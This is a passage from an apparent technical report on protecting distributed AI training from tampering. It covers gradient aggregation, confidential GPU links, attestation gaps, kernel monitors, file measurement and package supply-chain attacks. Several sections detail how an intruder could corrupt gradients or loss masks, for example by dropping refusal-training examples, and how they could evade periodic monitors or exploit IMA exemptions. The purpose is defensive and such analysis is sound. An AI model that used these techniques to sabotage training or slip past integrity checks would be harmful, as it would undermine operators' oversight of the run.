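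Worker 2 could instead forward −5 and −11 separately, each with its signature, but then every worker would have to receive every other worker's gradient. With 1,000 workers, each would receive 999 × 4 GB, or about 4 TB, per step. Cryptographers have also designed signatures that can be combined into a valid signature on the sum, but these need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, and training hardware rounds its sums.

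Signatures do help in the second half of the exchange, because the totals no longer change. Worker 3 can sign the finished −24, so worker 1 can't alter it before passing it to worker 2. Without that signature, worker 1 could send worker 2 a different total, but their copies of θ would then stop matching, and comparing them would reveal the problem.

In the first half, each hop needs its own protection. Each worker opens an authenticated connection to the next, using the keys tied to their reports. Worker 3 can then verify that the −16 came from the attested worker 2 and that nobody changed it in transit. The connection should also number its messages, or an attacker could record a partial sum and resend it at a later step.

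Worker 3 still relies on worker 2's software to have checked the −5 in the same way and added correctly. The total is therefore trustworthy only if every worker in the ring is sound. If each of 1,000 workers independently had a 99.99% chance of being sound, the probability that all were sound would be 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

### When a switch does the adding

Some network switches can add gradients together. In the example, the three workers would send −5, −11 and −8 to the switch, which would return −24 to each. Each worker sends its gradient only once, so a 4 GB gradient generates 4 GB of outgoing traffic per worker, compared with nearly 8 GB in a large ring.

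Worker 2 never handles worker 1's number, so it can no longer alter it. The switch can also check that each gradient came over a connection from an attested worker. But a compromised worker 2 can still send a false gradient of its own. If it sends 37 instead of −11, the total is again 24.

The drawback is that every worker now has to trust the switch. When a switch only forwards data, two workers can encrypt and authenticate their messages, so a malicious switch can only delay or drop them. A switch that adds has to read the numbers, so the encryption must end at the switch. It could then return a wrong total, such as 24, to every worker. Worker 1 has only its own −5 and the total it receives, so it could not detect the error.

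The switch therefore needs its own attestation report and a key tied to that report, and the workers have to check both before they send anything. Large networks may arrange such switches in a tree, with the lower ones passing partial sums upwards, and each switch is another place where a wrong number can enter.

### Which links the hardware protects

Inside a server, gradients travel between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, and between the GPUs and the CPU's memory over PCIe, which is slower. They reach other servers through a network card. As of the August 2025 release, NVIDIA's confidential mode treats these paths very differently (NVIDIA, 2025).

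The connection between a GPU and its confidential VM is encrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. In the basic mode, each VM can have only one GPU, so GPUs cannot exchange data directly. NVIDIA called this limit temporary. An eight-GPU server could still run eight VMs, but gradients would have to pass through the VMs' software to be combined.

Hopper also has a mode in which one VM controls eight GPUs and four NVSwitches. This mode encrypts PCIe traffic but not NVLink traffic. The VM has exclusive control of the switches, which should prevent the host's software from accessing them, but someone who can physically tamper with the NVLink connections could still read or change gradients as the GPUs combine them. NVIDIA also lists the driver's multicast functions as unsupported in this mode. NVIDIA's communication library uses those functions to add gradients inside an NVSwitch, so in-switch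 addition appears to be unavailable.

The eight-GPU mode also cannot replace its encryption keys while the VM is running, which matters for long runs. Each encrypted transfer uses up one of a limited supply of unique values, and the application crashes if the supply runs out. NVIDIA's remedy is to restart the VM, after which the worker needs a new key pair and report before it can rejoin the all-reduce.

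Direct transfers between GPUs and the network are not available at all. Large clusters often use a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network card read and write GPU memory without a detour through the CPU's memory. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing. A gradient has to take a longer route:

1. The GPU encrypts the gradient and sends it to the confidential VM.
2. Software in the VM decrypts it.
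3. The software encrypts it again for the next worker, over the connection tied to the attestation reports.
4. The network card sends the encrypted data, and the receiving worker reverses the process.

This is slower, but the network card handles only encrypted data, so it doesn't need to be trusted. If a card fetched unencrypted gradients straight from GPU memory, it would have to be attested as well, and the GPU would need a way to block every other card.

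NVIDIA has announced that the Vera CPU in its rack-scale Rubin generation supports confidential computing, which the earlier Grace CPU did not. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus, including all the NVLink connections among its 72 GPUs. That would close the NVLink gap in Hopper's eight-GPU mode.

So far these are descriptions of an announced design rather than independent tests, and VentureBeat adds the condition that the attestation claims must hold up in production. A training operator mainly needs the links to detect altered gradients, which encryption does only if it includes an authentication check.

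| Path | Status | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU to its confidential VM, Hopper and Blackwell | Shipped by August 2025 | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink, eight Hopper GPUs in one VM | Shipped by August 2025 | Not encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink, Blackwell | Not supported in confidential mode in August 2025 | None to assess |
| GPU directly to a network card | Incompatible with confidential mode in August 2025 | None to assess |
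| Confidential VM to another server | Possible with the customer's own software | Whatever that software provides |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink within a Rubin rack | Announced in January 2026 | Encrypted, according to the announcement |

A large training run spans many racks. For example, 1,000 workers with eight GPUs each would need 8,000 GPUs, or 112 racks of 72. Nertney and Gilson's June 2026 talk included a multi-node form of NVIDIA's confidential computing, but encrypting NVLink inside each rack doesn't protect gradients on the network between racks. Those connections need their own encryption and authentication, with keys tied to the attestation reports of the machines at both ends.

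## Compromise after the boot measurement

An authenticated connection tied to an attestation report shows which machine sent a gradient, but not whether that machine still runs the software in the report. A component can change at any point between being measured and being relied on, a period called the check-to-use gap (security researchers write TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use").

In 2008, Bratus and colleagues showed that a program can be altered after it is measured. They wrote a small login program, loaded it and measured it. They then added a kernel module, which is code that runs with the operating system's full privileges. The module changed one byte of the running program, in the instruction that acts on the password check, and the program then accepted any wrong password. The TPM's registers kept their approved values because nothing had measured the program again. Unloading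 the module restored the byte, so a later measurement would also have matched the approved value.

A change of this size can ruin a gradient. In the one-parameter model, worker 1 computes 2x(θx − y) for each example. If an intruder changes the minus to a plus in the running program, worker 1's gradient at θ = 2 goes from −5 to 25. The average of the two workers' gradients then goes from −8 to 7, so both workers move θ to 1.65 instead of 2.4.

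Some systems try to close the gap by having the TPM lock a key to the register values, so that a machine loses access to the key when its state changes. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a review of 110 publications from 2020 to 2025, describes one such design, AutoCert, as mitigating check-to-use attacks. But a TPM can respond only to changes that reach its registers, and the change to the login program never reached them. Bratus and colleagues give the example of a certificate authority whose signing key works only in the approved configuration. Someone who can modify memory at will can defeat that protection while the registers still hold the approved values.

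### How an intruder reaches a running worker

Bratus and colleagues gave themselves kernel access, but a real intruder has to obtain it, or at least get code running inside the training program. A confidential VM does little to prevent this, as Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues point out in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (2026).

Training workers load files from outside sources. Many training programs have saved parameters in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Someone who supplies a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) can therefore run code with the training program's privileges, which is enough to alter gradients without modifying the kernel.

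Operators start and stop programs across a cluster through a job-control service. If the service accepts commands from anyone who can reach it over the network, an intruder can run programs on the cluster without exploiting a bug. Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, did not require a login for its job interface by default. In *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were submitting jobs to exposed Ray clusters, mining cryptocurrency on them, and using them to attack other clusters. Those attackers mainly wanted computing power, but the same access would let someone tamper with a training run. Boot measurements would not reveal the tampering, because the approved code was working as its developers intended.

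An attacker can also exploit flaws in container software and drivers. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in the software that manages them can let a program inside one take control of the rest of the machine. In *NVIDIAScape* (2025), the security firm Wiz demonstrated such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. A malicious container image could make a privileged helper program load the attacker's code. NVIDIA released a fix, but a training run is protected only once its verifier rejects the old version's hash.

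Reinforcement learning can add a way to compromise the worker from inside the training run. To train a model to program, the system runs the code that the model writes and rewards the model when the tests pass. If that code runs on the worker, only a sandbox separates it from the software that computes the gradient. Running it on separate machines that hold no training keys removes much of the risk, although the scores they return still influence the gradient. Malicious software packages are another route, which the next section covers along with file measurement.

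### Changing the data and leaving the code alone

An intruder who has gained access to the training program may be able to alter what it computes by changing values in its memory, without changing its code. Many of these values change as the program runs, so a verifier has no fixed reference values to check them against.

One example is the loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples, or which words of a text, count towards the loss. Suppose worker 1's mask is (1, 1) and its program divides the total loss by the number of ones. If an intruder changes the mask to (1, 0), worker 1's gradient goes from −5 to −2 and the average from −8 to −6.5, but every hash of the program's code still matches. In a language model, an intruder could use the mask to drop the examples that train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

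A changed learning rate takes one step longer to affect a gradient. Suppose the intruder raises η from 0.05 to 0.5 on worker 1 only. After a step with the correct average of −8, worker 2 has θ = 2.4 but worker 1 has θ = 6. At the next step, worker 1 sends a gradient of 15 instead of −3. Worker 2 correctly sends −7, so the average is 4 instead of −5. Comparing the workers' copies of θ would reveal this attack, but not the altered mask.

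Current monitoring schemes mostly leave such attacks out. Spina and colleagues exclude attacks that change only data from the scope of their attestation framework, giving the example of a flag that marks a user as an administrator. Thomas and colleagues inspect the kernel's memory but not that of ordinary programs. They explain that inspecting a long-running program requires rules derived from its source code, and they consider deriving them delicate work. The rule for a learning rate could be simple, because the operator usually knows the schedule in advance, but a rule for the mask would probably be harder to write, because the correct mask is different for every batch.

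Thomas and colleagues prefer to avoid the problem by starting a fresh process for each input. A malicious input may corrupt the process that handles it, but that process ends before the next input arrives. A training program cannot easily work this way because it keeps θ in memory throughout the run. Some of the riskier jobs around it, such as converting a checkpoint or running a model's code, can use a fresh process each time.

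### Malware that leaves before the next check

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) explains why taking a new measurement after boot can still miss malware on microcontrollers, the small chips inside sensors and similar devices. If a utility checks an electricity sensor once a day, for example, malware can falsify the readings all day and restore the original software just before the check. Keeping the schedule secret doesn't help much, because the malware can watch the network connection and erase itself when a request for a check arrives.

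RATA is a small hardware circuit that records when program memory last changed. Software cannot alter the record, and the attestation report includes it. Erasing malware also changes program memory, so the record shows it. One version needs a secure clock. The other works without a clock, but the device has to authenticate the verifier's requests.

RATA is hard to apply to a training server. It depends on the microcontroller running code only from program memory, which seldom changes. A server keeps code and data in the same memory, and a training program may load libraries and compile GPU programs as it runs, so the recorded time of the last change would nearly always be very recent. Bratus and colleagues proposed watching writes to selected parts of memory instead, an approach that belongs with evidence about the gradient computation itself.

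Malware that leaves no trace in memory can still have lasting effects. Any gradient it altered has already updated θ. The malware may also have copied the worker's private key, which the intruder can keep using from another machine.

### What well-ordered checks force an adversary to do

A check made while the malware is present can also miss it if the intruder has corrupted the checking software. Rowe's *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* proves what an intruder must do to evade a set of checks made in the right order.

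Suppose a worker has four components:

- M, a monitor that runs outside the kernel's reach. The hardware measures it at boot.
- K, the kernel, which M checks.
- S, a scanner program, which M also checks. S runs on K, so a corrupted K can falsify what S sees.
- T, the training program, whose code S checks.

The system should measure from the bottom up, checking everything a measurement depends on before taking it. Here M checks K at second 0 and S at second 1, and S checks T at second 5. Rowe's argument applies when every result is clean although T was corrupt at second 5.

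1. S reported a corrupt T as clean. Rowe assumes that a sound measurer running on sound software always detects corruption, so either S or K must have been corrupt at second 5.
2. M had already checked both. If the corrupt one was sound at that check, the adversary corrupted it afterwards, within the last five seconds. This is a recent corruption.
3. If it was already corrupt at that check, M should have reported it. M did not, so M itself must have been corrupt. This is a deep corruption, and it could have happened at any earlier time since the hardware measured M.

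The general theorem uses two sets. D₁(T) contains the components that measure T and the software they run on, so here it is {S, K}. Applying the same rule to each member of D₁(T) gives D₂(T), which here is {M}. If all the results are clean but T was corrupt when measured, the adversary either corrupted a member of D₁(T) between that member's own measurement and T's, or corrupted a member of D₂(T) earlier.

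The wrong order gives the adversary much more time to corrupt K. If S checked T before M checked K, the adversary could have corrupted K a week earlier. K would hide the changes to T during the scan, and the adversary would then only have to repair K before M checked it. Rowe expects a quick repair to be easier than a quick corruption.

The theorem assumes that the root of trust is sound, that no component checks itself through a loop, and that the verifier knows the true order of the measurements. It also applies only if T is corrupt *when it is measured*. An intruder who alters the training program at second 6 and restores it at second 60, before the next scan, can escape the checks without a recent or deep corruption, because T is clean whenever S examines it.

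### Combining boot and runtime checks

Thomas, Rowe and colleagues applied these ideas to a working Linux computer that filters email passing from a restricted network to a more open one. At boot, a TPM records the loader, the kernel and the security policies. The kernel then enforces access rules that keep even an administrator away from the filtering and attestation software. A tool called LKIM periodically checks the running kernel's code and the structures that control what the kernel runs. The TPM signs the results only if the boot registers hold the approved values.

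They assume a strong adversary, who can log in as an administrator, corrupt the running kernel, and repair it quickly. But they exclude three abilities:

- changing the hardware or the firmware that starts the boot;
- carrying out a fast corruption timed to coincide with an attestation;
- designing malware around the particular checking tools in use.

A systematic search found no attack sequence that escaped detection, given these exclusions and assuming the access rules stay fixed unless the kernel is corrupt. Dropping any one of the restrictions allowed an undetected attack.

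For a valuable training run, the hardest exclusion to accept is that of tailor-made malware, because a capable attacker would have good reason to study the monitor. LKIM gets its information from the kernel it examines, so a rootkit (malware that hides in the kernel) could feed it false data. Thomas and colleagues ran a much easier kernel test. They loaded a ready-made malicious module from a kit for testing such monitors, and the next LKIM measurement revealed it. They also showed that a corrupted kernel could turn off the checks on program files. An intruder could then replace LKIM with a dummy that always reports a healthy kernel.

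One complete attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, of which LKIM used 5.05. Attesting every 15 seconds added little overhead, reducing the number of messages the system handled by 1.3%. These figures come from a four-core desktop computer with a TPM emulated in software, so they will probably differ somewhat on a GPU server.

### Checking every minute

Spina and colleagues turn periodic checking into a general framework for confidential VMs, described in a public review draft from May 2026. The research organisation MITRE wrote the draft with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary. Invary makes kernel-monitoring software, and three of the draft's contributors also worked on the paper by Thomas and colleagues, so the two documents are not independent support for the approach.

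The draft recommends a default interval of 60 seconds. One of the checks hashes the system-call table, the kernel's list of addresses for the functions that programs use to read files, send data and so on. A rootkit can replace the address of the file-reading function with that of its own code, which returns altered training examples. This changes the table's hash.

An intruder can get the same result without modifying the table by using kprobes, ftrace or tracepoints, which are Linux debugging features that attach extra code to functions inside the kernel. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that the basic checks miss such hooks. A monitor can find them by comparing every active hook with an approved list, and the draft requires a system that does not do this to disclose the omission.

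| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the system-call table | Replaced addresses in the table | Hooks attached to other kernel functions |
| Hash of the interrupt table, which directs hardware events and errors to kernel code | Replaced entries in the table | Hooks attached to other kernel functions |
| List of loaded kernel modules | An unapproved module on the list | Kernel changes that add no module |
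| Deeper inspection of kernel memory | Rootkits that alter the kernel's own structures | Changes to the training program's data |
| Monitoring of new programs and network connections | Programs or connections outside the expected pattern | An intruder who stays within the pattern |

The behavioural monitoring in the last row is better at detecting parameter theft than sabotage. A thief has to send the parameters somewhere, while an attacker who alters a loss mask can use the program that is already running and let the normal all-reduce send the resulting gradients.

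Suppose each training step takes 10 seconds and the monitor checks the worker once a minute. The worker then sends six gradients between checks. An intruder who arrives just after a check can corrupt all six before the next check can detect the intrusion, and one who leaves before each check and returns after it may never be detected. Corrupting even one gradient a minute would produce 43,200 bad gradients over a 30-day run.

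More frequent checks would narrow the gap but add overhead. At the speed that Thomas and colleagues measured, one attestation per 10-second step would keep the monitor busy more than half the time. Spina and colleagues also require a separate report from every GPU, which would mean 8,000 reports per round for 1,000 workers with eight GPUs each. The other option is to hold back each gradient until the next check passes. With a 60-second interval, that could make a 10-second step take up to 70 seconds, and the check still wouldn't show that the worker was clean when it computed the gradient.

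### Putting the monitor out of the kernel's reach

A monitor is more trustworthy if a compromised kernel cannot change it. AMD's SEV-SNP makes this possible by dividing a confidential VM's memory among up to four privilege levels, of which level 0 is the most powerful. Spina and colleagues describe running the software that judges the evidence at level 0 and the ordinary operating system at level 2 or 3. An intruder with full control of the kernel would still have to break into a more privileged level to change the software's judgment, which would be a deep corruption in Rowe's terms.

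Thomas and colleagues outline a different design that they have not built. The kernel runs at level 2 and LKIM at the less privileged level 3, but LKIM can read the kernel's memory directly, so it no longer has to rely on the kernel for information. Software at level 0 keeps the kernel out of LKIM's memory, and the signing keys are at level 1. LKIM cannot write to the kernel's memory, so a flaw in LKIM does not give an intruder another way to corrupt the kernel. This design should remove the need to exclude malware tailored to the monitor, but an adversary fast enough to strike during an attestation could still succeed.

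A separate monitor could also check at random times, without waiting for a request that malware could see. Suppose it checks on average once every 60 seconds, and malware needs to be present for 10 seconds to corrupt one gradient. The chance that no check falls within those 10 seconds is e^(−10/60), or about 85%. The chance of avoiding a check 30 times in a row is e^(−5), or about 0.7%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch an intruder who keeps coming back, provided that the monitor can recognise the change, but they will usually miss one who needs to corrupt only one gradient. Without clipping or filtering, one gradient can be enough to set θ to a harmful value.

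None of these monitors covers the whole computation. While the GPU computes the gradient, its memory holds the model's parameters and the programs it runs. Spina and colleagues note that evidence about how programs use GPU memory depends on what GPU makers expose, and that no standard for such evidence exists yet.

### Withdrawing a worker's credentials

A failed check protects the run only if the other workers stop accepting the machine's gradients. In the framework of Spina and colleagues, the machine's keys are revoked immediately after a failure. They recommend replacing the machine with a newly deployed one rather than repairing it in place, and the new machine must pass a full attestation.

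An intruder might instead stop the reports from going out. The draft therefore treats a machine as failed if it has sent no report for twice the reporting interval, which is 120 seconds, or 12 training steps, at the default setting. The draft also recommends that a worker's identity credentials last no more than two to three intervals. If notice of a failure never reached the other workers, they could keep accepting the machine for 120 to 180 seconds, or 12 to 18 steps.

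Short certificate lifetimes also limit how long a stolen key is useful. For networks of machines, Thomas and colleagues suggest creating a new key pair at each successful attestation and certifying it for a short time. Malware that copies the private key and disappears can then impersonate the worker only until the certificate expires. The key that signs the attestations needs stronger protection, because a thief who could use it could obtain new certificates indefinitely. Thomas and colleagues keep it inside the TPM.

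A certificate's expiry does not end an open connection unless the workers recheck the certificate. Workers in a ring may keep the same connections open for days, so whenever a certificate expires, they would have to authenticate each other again or close the connection. Removing a worker interrupts the all-reduce until the others form a new ring, so even a false alarm would stall training. Checking 1,000 workers once a minute means 1.44 million checks a day. If one check in a million failed without cause, the run would lose a healthy worker more than once a day on average.

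Revocation does not remove gradients already applied to θ. Once a check fails, the operator has to return every worker to a checkpoint from before the intrusion. The last successful check is only a guide to choosing that checkpoint, because the malware may have been present and then removed several times before a check detected it.

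## Libraries and generated code loaded after boot

A worker that no intruder ever touches can still send wrong gradients. Most of the code that computes a gradient loads after the kernel, and a boot chain that stops at the kernel has not measured it. That code includes:

- Python packages, including the operator's own training script;
- the training framework, such as PyTorch, which derives the gradient from the loss;
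- numerical libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which multiply matrices on the GPU;
- the communication library, often NVIDIA's NCCL, which carries out the all-reduce;
- GPU programs, some of which come ready-made in the libraries, while PyTorch's compiler can generate others during the run and save them in a cache.

Any of these can change the gradient. In the one-parameter model, suppose worker 1's communication library flips the sign of its gradient before the all-reduce. Worker 1 then contributes 5 instead of −5, the average goes from −8 to −3, and both workers move θ to 2.15 instead of 2.4.

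The right defence depends on how the bad library got there:

- It may have been outside the measured image, for example because a start-up script downloaded the newest version after boot. Measuring files as they load, or refusing unapproved ones, addresses this.
- It may have been malicious already when the operator approved the image. Its hash then matches the reference value on every worker, and the operator has to check where the library came from and how its publisher built it.
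- It may have been sound when it loaded, and an intruder changed it in memory afterwards. File checks don't detect this, so it needs the runtime monitors described in the previous section.

### Measuring files as they load

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which is part of the kernel, continues the measured boot into the files that load later. The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes how the kernel measures a file and how a verifier checks the result:

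1. A program asks the kernel to open a file, run it, or map it into memory, which is how programs load shared libraries. The kernel compares the request with a list of rules called the IMA policy. A rule might cover every file that anyone runs, or every file that the administrator account (root) reads.
2. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents.
3. Unless it has already recorded this measurement, the kernel adds the hash and the file's name to a log and extends a TPM register, normally register 10.
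4. The machine sends the log with a signed quote of the register. The verifier checks them as it checks the boot measurements, and looks up each entry in its list of reference values.

The first entry in the log is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which hold the boot measurements. This link matters because the kernel does the measuring. As Keylime's *Attestation Security* explains, the verifier can trust the IMA log only if the boot log shows an approved kernel. (Keylime is an open-source system that collects and verifies this evidence.)

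Under the same toy register rule (multiply by 31, add the measurement, keep the last three digits), suppose the first entry is 334, the training framework's measurement is 218 and the communication library's is 641. The register goes from 334 to 572 to 373. If the worker loads an altered communication library with the measurement 905, the register ends at 637. An intruder could edit the log to show 641, but the verifier's replay would then give 373, which doesn't match the 637 that the TPM signed. If the worker loads the two approved libraries in the opposite order, the register ends at 63. The verifier accepts either order because it checks this log entry by entry.

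According to Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, a single measured file that is missing from the approved list puts the machine into a failed state.

The log is more reliable for detecting a bad library than for confirming that an approved one loaded. The TPM does not check which program sends it a measurement, so any program on the machine can add false entries to the end of the log. Such a program cannot remove the entry for a bad library, but it could add one for the approved communication library when the worker had never loaded it. Keylime warns that a verifier could not tell this entry from a real one.

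Files can also change after the kernel measures them. If a program opens a file for writing while another program has it open for reading, IMA records a violation in the log. IMA does not detect changes to the file's copy in memory.

On rented machines, register 10 is usually part of a virtual TPM, which no certification programme covers, so the customer again has to trust the cloud provider. On a TDX machine, the VM's software can put the measurements into RTMR3 instead.

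### Refusing unapproved files

Measurement only records a bad library, so the library can keep affecting gradients until the verifier's next check. IMA's appraisal feature can stop the library from loading. The kernel compares the file with a hash or signature stored alongside it and denies access if they don't match.

Signatures are a much better choice than stored hashes. If the policy allows files to change, the kernel updates a file's stored hash whenever a program finishes writing to it, so a library edited by an intruder could end up with a valid hash. A signature needs a private key, which the operator can keep on another machine. But appraisal doesn't check file names and, like the signature check on GPU drivers, accepts old versions with known bugs. Measurement lets the verifier require the current version, because it records each file's name and hash together.

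Appraisal happens entirely on the worker, so a remote verifier needs evidence that appraisal was switched on and of the rules it applied. The measurements therefore have to cover the kernel's settings and the IMA policy.

Another Linux feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk image with a tree of hashes. A 20 GB image has about 4.9 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. The tool that builds the tree hashes every block with SHA-256 and packs the hashes, 128 at a time, into 38,147 new blocks. It repeats this on the new blocks to get 299 blocks, then 3, then 1. The hash of the last block is the root hash, and changing any byte of the image changes the root hash.

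If the operator puts the root hash on the kernel's command line and the boot chain measures the command line, the boot report covers all 20 GB. When the kernel later reads a block from disk, it checks the block against the tree, and the read fails if they don't match. The kernel keeps recently used parts of the tree in memory, so it seldom has to check all the levels.

dm-verity protects only the contents of the image. If a start-up script installs a package in a writable directory, dm-verity neither checks nor records it. Linux's Integrity Policy Enforcement can close this gap for ordinary programs by refusing to run any program, or map any library, that does not come from a volume protected by dm-verity.

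| Method | What the kernel checks | When | If the file is wrong | What the verifier gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMA measurement | Files covered by the policy | At first use | The file loads, and its hash goes into the log | One log entry per file |
| IMA appraisal | Files covered by the policy | Before use | The kernel denies access | Evidence that the rule was on, if the operator measures it |
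| dm-verity | Every block of the image | At each read from disk | The read fails | One root hash, through the boot report |

For a training run whose software stays the same for a month, the simplest arrangement is probably a read-only image with a rule against running anything else, because the verifier then checks one value instead of thousands. IMA is more useful when software changes between reboots, or when the operator wants a record of which files each worker loaded.

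### What the checks cost

*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested IMA by compiling the Linux kernel, a job that opens many files and runs many small programs. IMA measured every file that was run and every file that root read, and the compilation ran as root so that IMA would measure all the files it read. The overhead was not noticeable, but the results are on a logarithmic scale, which can hide a difference of a few per cent. Keylime detected policy violations in under one second.

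*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) gives more recent figures for a different kind of monitor, which watches AI agents on scientific computing clusters. The monitor made opening a file 24% slower and reading one 28.3% slower, but it slowed whole jobs by only 0.33% if they mostly computed and 3.87% if they mostly read and wrote files. Training resembles the jobs that mostly computed, since a worker loads its libraries once and then computes for weeks.

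Hashing the files takes little time. *snaproot* (2026) measured SHA-256 at about 0.8 GB per second, so hashing 8 GB of libraries once would take 10 seconds. But if the training program runs as root and the policy covers every file that root reads, the kernel will also hash the training data, which takes about 21 minutes per terabyte at that speed.

### Python files and generated GPU programs

The policies with the lowest overhead cover only files that the kernel runs or maps as code. Python packages mostly fall outside them because the kernel runs the Python interpreter, which then reads the packages as files. Wang, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told Linux developers in 2025 that when a script is passed to an interpreter, only the interpreter is measured. Such a policy would record an altered NCCL library but miss an altered Python file that flips the sign of every gradient.

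Measuring everything the training account reads would cover the Python files, but also a lot of data. Linux 6.14 added a more selective method: an interpreter can call the kernel to check whether it may run a script, and IMA measures the script during that check. This works only with interpreters whose developers have added the call.

Python compiles source files into bytecode, caches it, and loads the cached bytecode on later runs, so the policy has to cover both the source and the bytecode. By default, each bytecode file contains the modification time of its source, so two workers that install the same package separately can have different hashes for identical code. Building the image once and copying it to all the workers avoids this.

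Compiled GPU programs are harder to check. PyTorch's compiler generates them to suit the model, and the training program passes them to the GPU through the driver. If a GPU program exists only in memory, IMA has no file to hash, and the GPU's report does not list it either. If the program comes from the cache, the worker reads it as data. By default PyTorch keeps this cache under `/tmp`, which some Linux systems hold in memory, and IMA's built-in measurement policy skips file systems of that type. Anyone who can write to the cache could then replace a matrix multiplication with a faulty one without the change appearing in the IMA log.

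The compiler can also produce small CPU libraries that launch the GPU programs. IMA does measure those if they are on an ordinary disk, but their hashes may differ between compiler versions and GPU models, so the reference list won't contain them. The tempting solution is to tell the verifier to ignore the cache directory. Wang found a way to exploit such an exemption:

1. An intruder puts a malicious library in the ignored directory and loads it once. IMA records it, and the verifier skips the entry.
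2. The intruder moves the file to the communication library's usual location on the same file system.
3. The training program loads it. IMA treats it as the file it has already measured and adds no new entry, so the verifier sees nothing wrong until the next reboot.

An operator can avoid the exemption by compiling all the GPU programs on a build machine, storing them in the read-only image, and turning off compilation on the workers. The run then stops, or falls back to slower code, if it needs a program that nobody compiled in advance. Alternatively, each worker can start with an empty cache that only the training program can write to. In that case the verifier still gets no hash of the generated programs and has to infer that they are sound from the measured compiler and training code. That inference fails if an intruder gets inside the training program.

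*PDRIMA* (2025) reviews extensions of IMA that measure text files or keep separate logs for containers, and points out that they all still depend on a correct kernel.

### Keeping the reference list current

A verifier cannot distinguish a legitimate update from an attack, because both produce an unknown hash. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments with Keylime and IMA in which unexpected operating-system updates made attestation fail. The experiments also revealed five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection.

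If 1,000 workers update a library before the verifier's list includes the new version's hash, the verifier rejects all 1,000 and the run stops. The operator should add the new hash first, update the workers, and then remove the old hash so that outdated workers no longer pass.

*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) proposes signing the files that an update changes, so that the verifier can recognise them without a new list. The scripts in packages are another difficulty, because they may alter the system's configuration during installation.

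Keylime's policy tool can generate a reference list from a root file system or from repositories of RPM packages, the format that Red Hat and related Linux distributions use. A list made from RPM repositories would leave out anything installed with Python's package tools, which may be most of the relevant code on a training worker. A list made from the root file system of the finished image would include that code, but it would also approve everything else in the image, including any malware.

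### The Lightning compromise

On 30 April 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of `lightning` to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. The package is part of PyTorch Lightning, which manages the training loop for programs written with PyTorch, and has over 11 million downloads a month. *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, Costa's analysis for the security company Safety, compares the malicious files with the last clean version, 2.6.1.

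The attacker had added 19 lines near the top of `__init__.py`, a file that Python runs whenever a program imports the package. Those lines started a hidden background task. The task downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, and used it to run an 11 MB script that collected passwords and access keys. PyPI quarantined the two versions within hours.

The attacker wanted credentials and, as far as Costa's analysis shows, did not alter gradients. But the 19 lines ran inside any program that imported the package, so on a training worker, such code could have replaced the function that computes the gradient.

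File measurement would have produced different records depending on when the bad version reached the worker. Suppose the approved image contained version 2.6.1 and a start-up script upgraded it to 2.6.3. With a policy covering only programs and mapped libraries, IMA would have missed the changed `__init__.py` but recorded Bun, which was not on the list. If the policy also covered Python files, IMA would have recorded the changed file before any of the attacker's code ran, and appraisal could have blocked it.

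If the operator had built a new image that afternoon with version 2.6.3 in it, and made the reference list from that image, every Python file would have matched. IMA would still have recorded Bun, because the malware downloaded it later. A strictly read-only image might even have stopped the theft, since the malware tried to save Bun inside the package's own directory. But both protections depended on the attacker's choice to download Bun, and malware written entirely in Python, with no download, would have passed every check on all 1,000 workers.

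### When the approved hash is wrong

The simplest precaution is to avoid installing new versions automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an earlier attack on LiteLLM, a package for calling language models. Users downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. It recommends lock files, which list the exact hash of every package, and a waiting period of, for example, three days before installing a new release. Either measure would have kept version 2.6.3 out of most training images, though a lock file created while that version was available would have locked in the malware.

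Signed build records give a verifier something to check besides the hash. PyPI accepts two kinds. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, one identifies the automated publishing process that uploaded a release, and the other links the package to its source code and build system. The malicious Lightning versions had no such record, but neither did the genuine version 2.6.1, so a missing record did not show that a release was malicious. Other clues were that the project's public source repository had no release with either version number, and that the attacker had built the files with a different version of Python.

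A malicious package can also have a correct signed record. In December 2024 an attacker compromised Ultralytics, a package used in computer vision. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found that the attacker had tampered with a cache used by the project's build process. The project's real publishing process therefore released the first malicious versions with valid attestations. The attacker published a second batch with an old access token, and that batch could be identified because it had no attestations. Kurmi (2026) reported the same weakness in May 2026, when malicious JavaScript packages from the TanStack project carried valid build records that met a demanding standard.

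Reproducible builds address this kind of tampering. Several parties separately build the package from the published source, using the same tools and settings, and compare the results byte for byte. If three builders all get a communication library measuring 641, but the version on the download site measures 905, that version contains something that did not come from the source. A rebuild without the poisoned cache should have exposed the first Ultralytics versions. A rebuild from source should also have exposed the Lightning versions, because the attacker's lines were not in the project's main source code.

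This works only if the builders control small details. Costa noted that a Python package records the version of the tool that built it, which was 80.10.2 for the genuine Lightning release and 82.0.1 for the malicious ones. Even an honest rebuild would therefore produce a different hash if it used the wrong version. Outsiders cannot rebuild cuBLAS or NVIDIA's other closed-source libraries, so the operator has to rely on NVIDIA's signature for those.

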